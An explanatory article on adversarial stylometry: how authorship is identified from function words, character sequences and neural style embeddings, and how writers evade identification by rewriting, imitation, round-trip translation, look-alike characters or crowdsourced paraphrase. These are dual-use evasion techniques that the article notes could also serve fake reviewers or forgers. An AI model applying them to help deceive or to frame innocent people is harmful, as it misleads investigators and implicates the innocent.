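# Adversarial author obfuscation: how writers disguise their style and how the disguise is detected

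## How writing style identifies an author, and what a disguise must achieve

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to find out who wrote a text or to learn something about the writer. It relies on the observation that two people choose and arrange words differently even when they have the same thing to say, and that each makes much the same choices from one text to the next. Historians have applied it to the Federalist Papers, eighty-five essays published anonymously in the late eighteenth century to persuade New York to ratify the American constitution, and most studies attribute the disputed essays to James Madison. In 2013 Peter Millican and Patrick Juola analysed a pseudonymous novel and concluded that J.K. Rowling had probably written it, which she later confirmed (*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, 2019).

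Author obfuscation means deliberately changing one's writing habits to make the author of a text harder to identify. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) uses an invented case to show why someone might do this. Alice posts an open letter about harassment and unpaid overtime at her company, which has about 100 employees, and hides her internet address. Her employer, Bob, collects 6,500 words of reports and emails from each employee, compares them with the letter by computer and concludes with more than 90% confidence that Alice wrote it. Hiding her internet address doesn't protect her, because Bob identifies her from the writing in the letter.

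Anonymous peer reviewers, activists and journalists' sources are in much the same position as Alice. Others want a disguise for less sympathetic reasons, such as a seller of fake product reviews who needs twenty accounts to read like twenty customers. Brennan and colleagues mention the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus", whose American author posed as a Syrian woman. Other evidence exposed the hoax, but the blog's style also matched the author's own writing. Brennan and colleagues also quote Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman, who admitted that a stylometry program would have traced all of the project's press releases and correspondence to the same two people.

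### The habits that analysts count

Most methods begin with function words, the grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but". These appear often in nearly every document, whatever its subject, so an analyst can estimate how often a writer uses each one from a moderate amount of text. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) describes a small controlled test by Baayen and colleagues in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on set topics. Choosing between two students at a time, the researchers identified the right one in 81.5% of cases from the rates of 60 function words, and in 88.1% from 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

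These rates depend somewhat on the subject. In a corpus of Greek newspaper articles by two authors, also in Wang's survey, the rates of four of ten frequent function words shifted with the topic.

Character sequences are runs of two, three or more characters, including spaces and punctuation. "Organisation" contains "nis" where the American spelling has "niz", and frequent use of the past tense produces many instances of "ed". Because these sequences reflect spelling, grammar and subject matter all at once, they are powerful but hard to interpret. A run such as "bio" probably has more to do with the subject than with the writer. For parts of speech, a program labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on, and the analyst counts the labels instead of the words. Punctuation is also useful. When Grieve compared forty newspaper columnists, adding punctuation to a list of common words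 raised accuracy from 45% to 61%.

Misspellings can give a writer away more than any other habit. Rao and Rohatgi (2000), in *Can Pseudonymity Really Guarantee Privacy?*, could pick out three prominent members of a cryptography newsgroup by a handful of errors, among them "naiive", "propietary" and "consistantly". But a writer may get through a short text without making any of their usual mistakes, and a spelling checker removes most of them anyway, though it doesn't change how often the writer uses "but".

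### From counts to a name

Counting features of a text turns it into a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. Writeprints-Static, the feature set that Brennan and colleagues assembled for their experiments, has 557 numbers. The frequencies of function words make up 403 of them. Another 59 are for common pairs and triples of characters, 26 for letters of the alphabet, 21 for special characters, 10 for digits, 22 for parts of speech and 8 for punctuation. The last eight are broad measures such as the total number of words, average word length, the share of capitals, and how much of the vocabulary occurs only once or twice.

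The list simplifies the Writeprints method of Abbasi and Chen, which builds a separate feature set for every author. Writeprints is slow because it uses tens of thousands of features, some of which (such as the most common misspellings) depend on the texts under study. Brennan and colleagues found that their fixed list gave comparable precision on their own data with much less computing. Many of the features predate Writeprints. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* traces them to Zheng and colleagues, who used 270 features to identify authors among 20 candidates with 97.69% accuracy. The articles were only 84 to 346 words long, but there were at least 30 from each candidate.

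A classifier then learns from texts whose authors are known. Brennan and colleagues cut each person's 6,500 words into passages of about 500, which gave roughly thirteen points per author in a space of 557 dimensions. Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that separates two authors' points with the widest margin. With more than two authors, the software can repeat the calculation for each pair. The classifier attributes a new text according to where its point falls relative to these boundaries. To measure accuracy, the researchers held back a tenth of the passages, trained on the rest, and repeated this until every passage had been tested.

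Much cruder measurements also work to a degree. The same researchers tried a neural network on nine simple quantities, such as average sentence length and readability scores. Its accuracy fell from 63% with 5 candidates to 25% with 40, compared with 20% and 2.5% for random guessing.

A writer who tries to hide by replacing conspicuous nouns and adjectives leaves the 403 function-word features almost unchanged. But each replacement slightly changes the counts of letters and letter pairs, so even a clumsy edit moves the point representing the text. The writer will find it hard to judge by eye whether the point has moved far enough and in a useful direction.

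### A worked example

Burrows's Delta is simpler than the SVM, and a reader can calculate it by hand. Suppose an analyst has enough writing by Anna, Boris and Clara to know how often each uses three function words. The figures are invented and give occurrences per 1,000 words.

| | the | of | but |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 30 | 8 |
| Boris | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| Clara | 70 | 40 | 6 |
| Anonymous text | 52 | 28 | 7 |

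If Delta compared raw rates, "the" would far outweigh "but" simply because "the" is so common. Delta therefore standardises each rate by subtracting the three authors' average and dividing by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they differ. The averages are 60, 30 and 6, and the standard deviations are 10, 10 and 2. Anna's standardised rates are −1, 0 and +1, Boris's are 0, −1 and −1, and Clara's are +1, +1 and 0. Those of the anonymous text are −0.8, −0.2 and +0.5.

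Delta is the average absolute difference between the standardised rates of the text and those of a candidate. With $n$ words in the list,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i(\text{text}) - z_i(\text{candidate})|$$

For Anna the three differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.30. The average is 1.03 for Boris and 1.17 for Clara. Anna's distance is the smallest, so the analyst correctly names her.

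If Anna replaces three of the seven "but"s in her 1,000-word text with "though" or "yet", her standardised rate of "but" falls from +0.5 to −1, which is also Boris's value.

| | Delta before | Delta after |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Boris | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| Clara | 1.17 | 1.33 |

Anna moved the attribution to Boris by changing three words in a thousand, the minimum needed. So few changes were enough because the three authors differ little in their use of "but", which makes each occurrence worth half a standard deviation. To shift "the" as far, she would have to add or remove fifteen occurrences. The edit also raises a moral problem, because it makes Boris the suspect.

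Changing the result of a real analysis is much harder. According to Wang, most distances of this family work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words. In a list of 1,000, Anna's three edits to "but" would change the average by 0.0015 at most, and the replacement words may be on the list too. She would have to change the frequencies of many words at once and know whether to raise or lower each one. Anna also knew the analyst's word list and her colleagues' habits, which a whistleblower normally does not. Delta is still in use. The free stylometry package *stylo* includes it, and *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026) used that package to test a set of disguises.

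### Style embeddings

In newer work, analysts usually let a neural network learn which features to use. The network converts each text into a style embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts by the same author lie close together. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, a widely used example.

The network condenses short excerpts from a collection of up to sixteen texts by one person into a list of 512 numbers. Researchers trained it on batches of 256 collections, two from each of 128 authors. For each collection, training adjusts the network to make the collection's list more similar to the list for the same author's other collection, relative to the lists for the 254 collections by other people. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. After training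 on writing by a million users of the discussion site Reddit, the network can compare people whose writing it has never processed.

The Reddit network also works on other kinds of text, though less well than a network trained on them. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested it on reviews by 35,000 Amazon customers, and the right author was among the eight closest matches 69% of the time, compared with 83% for a network trained on Amazon reviews. When they tested the Amazon network on Reddit, it scored only 24%. They attribute the difference to the size of the Reddit data and the variety of subjects people discuss there. The amount of text matters at least as much. On a collection of blogs, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.76 for LUAR from single posts and 0.96 from five. AUC is the chance that a random pair of texts by one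 author scores as more similar than a random pair by two authors, so guessing would give 0.5.

A writer cannot use an embedding as a list of habits to correct, because none of its 512 numbers stands for commas or for "but". The numbers may not even measure style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that this kind of training doesn't guarantee that they do, because the network can use anything that stays constant in an author's posts, including a favourite subject. Wang cites an experiment on a similar network, whose AUC was 0.79 when the texts by different authors came from anywhere on Reddit, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation and so shared a topic. Someone who posts only about beekeeping could change every function word, and such a network might still recognise them by their subject.

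### Attribution, verification and profiling

Bob's problem is attribution, choosing the author from a set of candidates. In verification, the analyst decides whether two texts have the same author. Juola has described a court case involving verification, in which an asylum-seeker claimed to have written newspaper articles critical of his government. If he had written them, he would have faced persecution at home, so his case depended on whether he was the author. In profiling, the analyst infers a trait such as gender or age and may never learn a name. Profiling is often easier than attribution, but it is also easy to get wrong. In one study of weblogs, diary entries tended to use the first person and comments on the news the third, and this difference in genre explained patterns that a careless analyst would have mistaken for effects of the writers' gender.

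The same vectors work for all of these. To decide from a distance whether two texts have the same author, the analyst needs a threshold. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), which adapts LUAR for verification, uses the median distance between pairs in the training data. An analyst could choose a stricter threshold, which would rule out more people who didn't write the text but also miss more true matches.

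Attribution depends heavily on the candidate set. With a closed set, the analyst assumes that the author is on the list, so the method always returns a name, even when the real author is missing. An open set allows the answer "none of these". Accuracy also tends to fall as the list grows. Wang reports work by Koppel and colleagues in which it fell from nearly 100% with two authors to 46% with 10,000 bloggers. But when the researchers accepted only answers that held up under repeated testing, 93.2% of those answers were right, and the method still identified 39.3% of the authors. An analyst who can decline to answer in doubtful cases is therefore more dangerous than one would expect from the overall accuracy.

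### How the threat grew

In 2000, when privacy tools concentrated on hiding where a message came from, the IBM researchers Rao and Rohatgi asked whether the text alone could link two pseudonyms of one person. From five years of posts to sci.crypt, a public newsgroup on cryptography, they selected 84 people who had each written more than 10,000 words. For 42 of them, they divided each person's posts by date into an "earlier" and a "later" pseudonym, which made 126 pseudonyms in all.

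For each pseudonym, they computed the rates of a list of function words. Because the rates of different words rise and fall together, they used principal component analysis to replace them with a smaller number of uncorrelated combinations, typically about fifty. They then linked two pseudonyms whenever each was the other's nearest neighbour. This correctly linked the pseudonyms of 34 of the 42 people whose writing had been divided, with one false match. With a minimum of 5,000 words, it did so for 40 of 68 people, with two false matches. Results at around 6,500 words, a figure that reappears in the story of Alice and Bob, were almost as good as at 10,000.

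They also looked for seven of these people on a mailing list about internet security, and the nearest newsgroup author was the right one for five of them. Formal technical standards by the same kind of author matched poorly with newsgroup posts, presumably because their registers differ so much. Rao and Rohatgi concluded that people who wrote short anonymous messages were not yet at risk, but anyone who had written a few thousand words under one pseudonym was. One countermeasure they discussed was machine translation into another language and back, which they called somewhat facetious given the translators available at the time.

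Twelve years later, Narayanan and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 100,000 bloggers. According to Wang's summary, they measured 1,188 features and, given three posts by an unknown blogger, ranked the right blog first in 20% of cases. The apostrophe, full stop and comma were among the ten most informative features. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts, so a 20% success rate can help an investigator who has other clues, though it would be useless in court. Both studies needed a list of candidates with samples of their writing, which the language models of late 2026 can often do without.

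### What the analyst may know

How much protection a disguise gives depends on what the analyst has to work with, starting with a list of candidate authors. Bob can assume that one of his hundred employees wrote the letter, but a stranger who finds it online has no such list.

The analyst also needs enough of the writer's other texts. Wang cites a study by Eder that put the minimum for English novels at about 5,000 words and found more than 60% false attributions at 1,000. The texts should also resemble the questioned text. In one experiment, 18 people typed new essays into a web browser without being asked to disguise their style. The essays differed from their earlier formal writing on 12 of 15 common stylistic measures, and classifiers trained on the earlier writing did worse on the essays. So when an experiment compares old coursework with newly typed disguised passages, part of the drop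 in accuracy may have nothing to do with the disguise. The experiment needs undisguised passages from the same sitting as a control.

Finally, the analyst may know that the writer used a disguise, and perhaps which one. If Bob suspects a particular rewriting program, he can run all his employees' emails through it and train his classifier on the output. Many experiments leave this possibility out, which makes the disguise look more effective than it would be against such an analyst. A writer with a copy of the analyst's classifier can revise her text until the classifier fails, but Alice doesn't know what software Bob will buy. She depends on transferability, the degree to which a disguise built against one classifier also misleads another.

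### Safe, sound and sensible

*Author Obfuscation* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2016) sets out three tests for a disguise within PAN, an evaluation campaign in which research teams run their programs on common tasks. PAN's *Author Masking* defines an obfuscation program as safe if a forensic analysis of its output does not reveal the original author, sound if the output keeps the meaning of the original, and sensible if the output is inconspicuous. PAN measures safety with four verification programs and asks people to read the texts to judge the other two. A good safety score therefore means only that those four programs failed, which is weaker than the definition.

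A writer can easily pass some of these tests by failing another. An unaltered text is perfectly sound and sensible but offers no safety. If Alice posted a stranger's essay about gardening, it would be safe and read well, but it would not tell anyone about the unpaid overtime. Passing all the tests at once is harder. Replacing three "but"s is easy, but English has no ready substitute for "the" or "of", so a writer who wants to change how often those words appear has to recast whole sentences, and each new sentence may say something slightly different or slightly odd.

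Dilworth encountered this trade-off with a disguise that applies several techniques in sequence. Translating a text through Spanish and German and paraphrasing it line by line made it safer but damaged both its meaning and readability. For some sentences, the paraphrasing software returned only the string "888-353-1299", repeated. Using a language model to rewrite the text in the voice of an invented person repaired much of this damage. However, the instructions called for cultural references and gaps in knowledge to suit that person, which encouraged the model to change the content.

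The most effective technique in Dilworth's test combined invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets and some British spellings. A human reader notices almost nothing, so the technique seems to avoid the usual conflict. But the test involved only one manifesto and three candidate authors, and Dilworth concedes that an analyst can undo the trick by cleaning up the characters first, so it would work against Bob only if Bob skipped that step.

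How much each test matters depends on the writer. Alice may not care if Bob can tell that she put her letter through a translator, as long as he still has a hundred suspects. A literary forger must also hide the disguise, because a reader who suspects one will start to doubt the whole document.

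## Disguise by hand and by round-trip translation

The simplest disguise is to write differently. It needs no software, which matters because, as *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) points out, a whistleblower may have no computer that her employer doesn't monitor. Round-trip translation, in which a program translates the text into another language and back, is almost as simple. Early experiments suggested that writing differently made attribution no better than guessing and that translation hardly helped. Later experiments found a much smaller difference between the two, largely because the early ones had measured the effect of writing differently against the wrong baseline.

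### The first experiments

For *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (2009), Brennan and Greenstadt collected about 5,000 words of formal writing from each of fifteen people, then asked each for two new 500-word passages. In the first, participants described their neighbourhood to a friend who had never been there, and had to hide their identity through their writing style without being told how, which made this unguided obfuscation. For the second, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and narrated their own day in the third person, imitating his stark prose. The disguises took them 30 to 40 minutes.

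On undisguised passages, three attribution methods averaged 95%, 79% and 92% accuracy with two to five candidates. On the obfuscated passages they did about as well as guessing, and their best result was 62.5%, with only two candidates. On the imitations they averaged less than 5% accuracy. When McCarthy was one of the candidates, the methods attributed between 68% and 91% of the imitations to him.

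The researchers had permission to publish twelve of the fifteen sets of texts. In *Analyzing Stylometric Approaches to Author Obfuscation*, Juola and Vescovi (2011) tried 1,080 methods on these twelve, combining several ways of cleaning up the text with fifteen types of feature and nine statistical procedures. On average, the methods named the right author for 9.9% of the obfuscated passages, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The best methods got five of the twelve right, but guessing would produce about two scores that good in 1,080 attempts.

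The type of feature mattered more than the procedure. Methods that counted three-character sequences averaged 21.3%, and 26 of the 28 best methods used them. Juola and Vescovi suggest that a writer can easily choose different words but has little control over how often particular letters occur.

Character sequences gave no such advantage on the imitations. On average, the methods attributed 48% of these to McCarthy. That figure includes one procedure that attributed every imitation to him, whichever features it used, probably more because of how the procedure works than because the imitations were good.

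### Forty-five writers

For their larger 2012 study, Brennan and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for money. The researchers paid three dollars, plus two more to anyone who followed the quality guidelines. Of the 100 people who sent in texts, they kept the 45 who had followed the instructions, regardless of how well they wrote. Each had supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier writing, mostly essays and reports. The two disguise tasks were the same as before, except that the description of the neighbourhood was now part of a college application. Everyone did the obfuscation task first, because the researchers worried that people who had just imitated McCarthy would keep doing so. The whole job took about an hour.

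They tested three classifiers. Two were the neural network with nine simple measurements and the SVM with the Writeprints-Static features. The third, which Clark and Hannon had developed, looks at choices between synonyms. If a word has many synonyms, an author who picks it has passed over many alternatives, so the choice reveals more than the choice of a word that has none. For each candidate the method computes

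$$\text{match} = \sum_{w} n_w \, s_w$$

over all the words $w$ that the unknown text shares with the candidate's known writing. Here $s_w$ is the number of synonyms in a dictionary and $n_w$ is how often the word occurs in common. The candidate with the highest total is the answer. The method skips the 319 most common English words, so it ignores most function words and relies on vocabulary, which depends heavily on the subject.

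The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of candidates from the 45 writers at each set size from 5 to 40, in steps of five. They trained the classifiers on the earlier writing and tested them on the disguised passages. On the obfuscated passages, the neural network and the synonym method did about as well as guessing, and only the SVM did better. On the imitations, all three were at chance or below it. When the training data included McCarthy's own prose, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, though the SVM made this mistake about half as often as the other two.

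Brennan and colleagues mention that some participants disguised their writing poorly. They also noticed that the classifiers kept attributing other people's obfuscated passages to the same few writers. In a real investigation, those writers would come under suspicion because someone else had disguised their own style well.

### What the writers changed

After the experiments, many participants said that they had tried to hide by "dumbing down" their writing, with shorter sentences and plainer words. For McCarthy they had aimed at grim description. To check, Brennan and colleagues calculated the change in each feature as

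$$C = 100 \times \frac{f_{\text{disguised}} - f_{\text{regular}}}{f_{\text{regular}} + 1}$$

where $f$ is the feature's average value in each kind of text. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when a feature never occurs in the regular writing. It also shrinks the changes in rare features, so that a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 50 and not as 100.

The features that changed most included word and sentence length, the readability score, and the rates of personal pronouns, verbs and adjectives. Both kinds of disguise had shorter words and sentences than the regular writing and were easier to read. Several of these features are among the nine that the neural network measures, which may help explain why it did so badly on the disguised texts.

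The regular writing in this comparison consisted of term papers and work reports. Most people probably use shorter words to describe their street than they do in such documents, whether or not they are disguising their style. Brennan and colleagues concede that the extra pronouns in the imitations probably also come from the task, which was to tell the story in the third person. The measured change in style and the fall in accuracy therefore combine the effects of the disguise and the task.

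### Why the missing control group matters

The researchers measured accuracy without a disguise by testing the classifiers on held-back passages of each participant's earlier writing. Participants typically submitted five documents, so the training data usually included other passages from the same document as a test passage. If a student had submitted an essay on whaling, the classifier could learn to associate words like "harpoon" with that student.

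The disguised passages offered no such help because they were on a new subject and in a new genre. Accuracy would have fallen even if nobody had tried to hide, as it did for the 18 people who typed undisguised essays into a browser. The study had no group that wrote the same new passage without a disguise, so it attributed the whole fall to the disguise.

In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) first reanalysed the passages from the original 45 writers. Their version of the SVM named the right author of 82.1% of the undisguised passages among 40 candidates, almost exactly the original result. But they prepared the features more carefully, dividing the counts by the document's total and then standardising each feature, much as Delta does. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, the SVM then identified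 about 35% of the obfuscated passages with 5 candidates and about 15% with 40, where guessing gives 20% and 2.5%. Part of the disguise's apparent success in 2012 therefore came from how the analyst had set up the software.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with new people recruited on Mechanical Turk in the spring of 2019. This time everyone wrote a single essay, about their neighbourhood. They randomly assigned participants to be told to obfuscate, to be told to imitate McCarthy, or to receive no instruction about style, as a control. After exclusions, there were 21 people in the control group, 27 who obfuscated and 17 who imitated. Wang and colleagues also put the control essays through Google Translate, by way of German, Japanese, or German followed by Japanese.

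The table gives the SVM's accuracy in per cent. There were too few imitators for a test with 20 candidates.

| Candidates | Guessing | Control | Obfuscation | Imitation | Via Japanese | Via German | Via both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 48.9 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 36.6 | 14.0 | 21.5 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 32.3 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 20.8 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
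| 20 | 5.0 | 30.2 | 4.3 | – | 19.6 | 22.6 | 23.6 |

With ten candidates, the SVM identified only 36.6% of people who did not try to disguise their writing. Its accuracy on the undisguised passages from 2012 was more than 80%, with four times as many candidates. The two figures come from different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about two thirds of the fall from 80% to 14% would have happened without any disguise.

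The remaining third still helps Alice. If Bob has ten suspects, he names her more than one time in three when she writes her letter without a disguise, but only one time in seven when she does what the obfuscation group did.

Obfuscation worked better than imitation here, the reverse of the result against the SVM in the original data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the participants may have differed in skill, or that McCarthy's style suits an account of one's day better than a description of one's neighbourhood.

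### How certain the replication is

Wang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for every comparison with the control group. If the disguise did nothing, a difference this large would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. They also report effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, of up to 6.89. Cohen's d is the difference in accuracy divided by its typical spread across candidate sets, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

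Both figures overstate the certainty because the test treats overlapping sets as separate observations. As in 2012, the researchers drew 1,000 candidate sets of each size, but all the sets reuse the essays of the same 17 to 27 people. There are only 21 ways to choose 20 people out of 21, so the 1,000 control sets of that size include only 21 distinct sets, each repeated dozens of times. Drawing more sets would lower the p-value without adding evidence about how well people can disguise their writing.

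The overlap also inflates the effect size, because sets that contain nearly the same people give nearly the same accuracy, which shrinks the spread. As the number of candidates rises from 5 to 20, the accuracy lost to obfuscation grows from 19.5 to 25.9 percentage points, while the effect size grows sixfold, from 1.12 to 6.89.

It is safer to convert these percentages to counts of writers. With 20 candidates, 30.2% of the 21 control writers is about six people, and 4.3% of the 27 obfuscators is about one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02 for that difference, so obfuscation probably helped. For imitation with 15 candidates, the counts are about seven of 21 control writers and three of 17 imitators, giving a p-value of about 0.24, so the apparent benefit could easily be luck. The ranking of the two disguises is equally uncertain,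 since with ten candidates the SVM identified the equivalent of about four people in each group.

The classifier also chose only among suspects from the same group as whoever wrote the essay, so it compared imitations with imitators and control essays with control writers. If the 17 imitators happened to have more distinctive styles than the others, their disguises would seem less effective than they were. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but not reliably in groups of this size. Using all 65 participants as suspects for every essay would have reduced the problem.

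All of this evidence concerns attributing passages of about 500 words. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* found no test of hand-made disguises against verification. It also doubts that anyone can keep up such a disguise for long, because writing style is a habit. An anonymous blogger, for example, has to remember to use the disguise in every post.

### Round-trip translation

When a program translates English into German and back, it chooses the function words and word order of the final English, and ideally only the content of the original survives. Rao and Rohatgi raised the idea of disguising style this way half in jest in 2000, and after the 2009 experiments people kept asking Brennan and colleagues whether it would work.

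They tried it with Google's and Bing's translators on the older collection of twelve writers, going through German, Japanese or both. Google's translator disguised the writers poorly. The synonym method was 84.5% accurate on the original texts and 84.8% accurate after translation through Japanese and back. The accuracy of an SVM and a neural network, both limited here to the nine simple measurements, fell from about 65% to about 45% through Japanese and to between 50% and 59% through German. The researchers concluded that a writer could not rely on such a reduction. According to *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (2021), Caliskan and Greenstadt could still attribute more than 90% of texts after two or three translations, and could tell which translator had produced them.

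The comparison with disguise by hand, which seemed to reduce attribution to guesswork, was unfair to translation and made it look hopeless. The translated passages came from the participants' earlier writing, so they kept each person's usual topics, while the hand-disguised passages were all about neighbourhoods or daily routines. The difference is clearest with the synonym method, which did no better than guessing on the obfuscated passages but was unaffected by translation through Japanese. This is probably because the method relies on vocabulary, and an essay on whaling still uses words about whales after translation.

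In the replication, both kinds of disguise started from essays on the same subject. With ten candidates, translation through Japanese reduced the SVM's accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, compared with 15.1 for imitation and 22.6 for obfuscation. Translation was thus nearly as effective as imitation and took no effort from the writer. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference amounts to only a few people. With 20 candidates, the SVM identified about six of the 21 control writers from their original text and about four after translation through Japanese.

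### Old and new translators

The translation software had also changed. In 2012 Google and Bing used statistical translation, which breaks a sentence into short phrases, finds likely equivalents in tables compiled from existing translations, and joins them. This method often gets the relationships between parts of a long sentence wrong. In 2016 Google introduced neural translation, in which a network processes the whole sentence and then produces the translation word by word. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* notes that all but one of the round-trip translation studies it reviews predate this change.

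Neural translators make the result much easier to read, but it is unclear whether they also hide style better, because none of these studies tested an old and a new translator on the same texts against the same classifier. A good translator may even hide style less well, since a perfect one could return the original text unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that sentences do sometimes come back unchanged, especially short ones, and that this happened less often through Japanese. This is consistent with Japanese having lowered accuracy the most.

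Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, retested round-trip translation with a neural translator from Facebook, using undisguised texts by some of the 45 writers of 2012. Attribution accuracy fell from 96.4% to 84.0% with 5 candidates and from 77.6% to 64.2% with 10. Round-trip translation did better on these texts than two programs designed for obfuscation. It had almost no effect on a collection of news stories, where accuracy with 10 candidates fell from 67.3% to 65.3%.

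The effect depended heavily on what the analyst counted. With 5 candidates, a classifier that used sequences of parts of speech fell from 90.0% to 67.3%, while one that used sequences of words stayed at 96.4%. Translation changes a writer's grammar but not the subject matter, so it protects people best when their subject doesn't identify them. It also leaves personal details in place. *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation* (2021) gives the example of a text that begins "me and my husband", which still mentions the husband after repeated translation.

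Altakrori and colleagues also considered the danger to innocent people. A classifier gives each candidate a probability, and an analyst who gets 90% for Boris is more likely to accuse him than one who gets 25%. They measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability for candidate $i$ and $K$ is the number of candidates. Dividing by $\log_2 K$ puts the result on a scale from 0, when the classifier is certain of one person, to 100%, when it considers everyone equally likely. With 5 candidates from the 2012 collection, translation raised the average from 73.9% to 82.3%, more than any other disguise they tried. They think this is because translated text has a generic style that doesn't resemble anyone in particular.

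### Lost meanings and copied mistakes

The first two rows of this table come from the statistical translators that Brennan and colleagues used, and the rest come from the neural translator in the replication.

| Route | Original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German | "the things you put into your head are there forever" | "the things that you are dead set on always there" |
| German, Japanese | "They passed through the city at noon of the day following" | "They crossed the city at noon the next day" |
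| Japanese | "We were just young kids without a care in the world" | "We were young children without worrying about the world" |
| Japanese | "It is a really perfect place to live" | "It is a really perfect place to live" |
| German | "home to many hours of caffeine fueled cramming" | "in which many hours of caffeine were founded" |
| German | "The people don't feel as optomistic as they used to" | "People don't feel as optomistic as before" |
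| German | "the kids usually play footbal" | "the children usually play foot bales" |

A sentence from *The Road* about things in one's head was translated through German and Japanese and back into English, and it then began "You are dead, that there always is set". A simpler sentence about the city kept its meaning, but its style hardly changed. Brennan and colleagues found that translations which disguised the style and kept the meaning were rarer than ones that were wrong, incoherent or too similar to the original.

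The neural translator rarely changed the meaning seriously, and Wang and colleagues trace many of the bad translations to unusual phrasing or spelling mistakes in the original. In one serious failure, a writer's remark that a grocery store was a five-minute walk from a woman's house became "She came from her house 5 minutes from her house". A spelling checker won't catch this because the sentence is grammatical English, so the writer has to compare every line with the original.

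"Optomistic" is a different kind of failure. The translator did not recognise the word and copied it, leaving in the text an error that might identify the writer. Correcting the spelling before translating would prevent both this and the foot bales.

Automatic measures of how well a disguise preserves meaning can mislead. In tests by Altakrori and colleagues, round-trip translation ranked last of four disguises on scores based on shared words, because it rephrases so much. It ranked first when a program generated questions from the original text and checked whether the rewritten text gave the same answers. The comparison used 212 sentences, and no human readers rated them.

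### What the translation service learns

To disguise her letter with a free translation website, Alice would have to send the undisguised version to the company that runs the site. If Bob monitors the office network, he may also notice that one employee contacted a translation service shortly before the letter appeared.

Wang and colleagues used Google's online service in their experiment, but they call it an unacceptable risk for a whistleblower who is hiding from a government or a large company. They advise people at high risk to use only tools that work offline. The Facebook translator that Altakrori and colleagues tested runs on the user's own computer and is free to download, but installing it takes some technical skill.

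### Asking strangers to rewrite the text

A writer can also have someone else do the rewriting. Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik (2014), in *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing*, tested this with reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate restaurants and other businesses. They took 100 reviews by each of 40 reviewers, leaving the name on 95 and removing it from the other five. The analyst had to match each anonymous group of five to its author.

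Their method counted sequences of three letters and pairs of parts of speech, and compared the anonymous reviews with each candidate's named ones by a chi-squared distance:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s} \frac{(a_s - b_s)^2}{a_s + b_s}$$

Here $a_s$ and $b_s$ are the frequencies of the sequence $s$ in the anonymous and the named reviews. The distance is 0 when all the frequencies match. For the reviews that were later rewritten, the closest match was the right reviewer 95% of the time with 40 candidates and 77.5% with 1,000.

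They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk an average of 12 cents each to rewrite the anonymous reviews in their own words, keeping the meaning and the proper names. Five workers rewrote each review. The researchers accepted 882 of the 1,000 submissions and rejected the rest as the wrong length, unfaithful, meaningless or too close to the original. For the test, they picked one version of each review at random. Accuracy fell from 95% to 55% with 40 candidate authors, and from 77.5% to 10% with 1,000.

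These comparisons avoid the flaw of the 2012 study because the reviews were about the same restaurants before and after, so the whole difference comes from the rewriting. However, the analyst still linked more than half of the authors when there were only 40, without trying to allow for the disguise. One reason may be the amount of known writing, which *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* puts at almost 15,000 words per reviewer. Another is the subject matter, which, in an example from Almishari and colleagues, would identify someone who reviewed only Antarctic cruises.

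Most workers kept the order of the original and changed the sentences one at a time. They swapped in synonyms, moved the subject and verb around, or turned active sentences into passive ones. Other workers gave the rewrites an average of 4.29 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but there were still small errors. One reviewer wrote that the stuffed eggplant was better at a rival restaurant, and in the rewritten version the reviewer had ordered it. The same rewriter described a woman serving food as looking "smug", which a rater thought harsher than the original.

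Almishari and colleagues compared this with machine translation through a random series of languages, using Google's statistical system. Longer series hid the authors better: with 1,000 candidates, attribution accuracy fell to 42.5% after four languages, 31% after seven and 25% after nine. The text also got worse, and readers rated the nine-language versions 2.85 out of 5. The remark about the stuffed eggplant at China Garden became "China filling the park" after passing through Welsh, Irish, Ukrainian, Yiddish, French, Korean, Esperanto, Norwegian and Malay.

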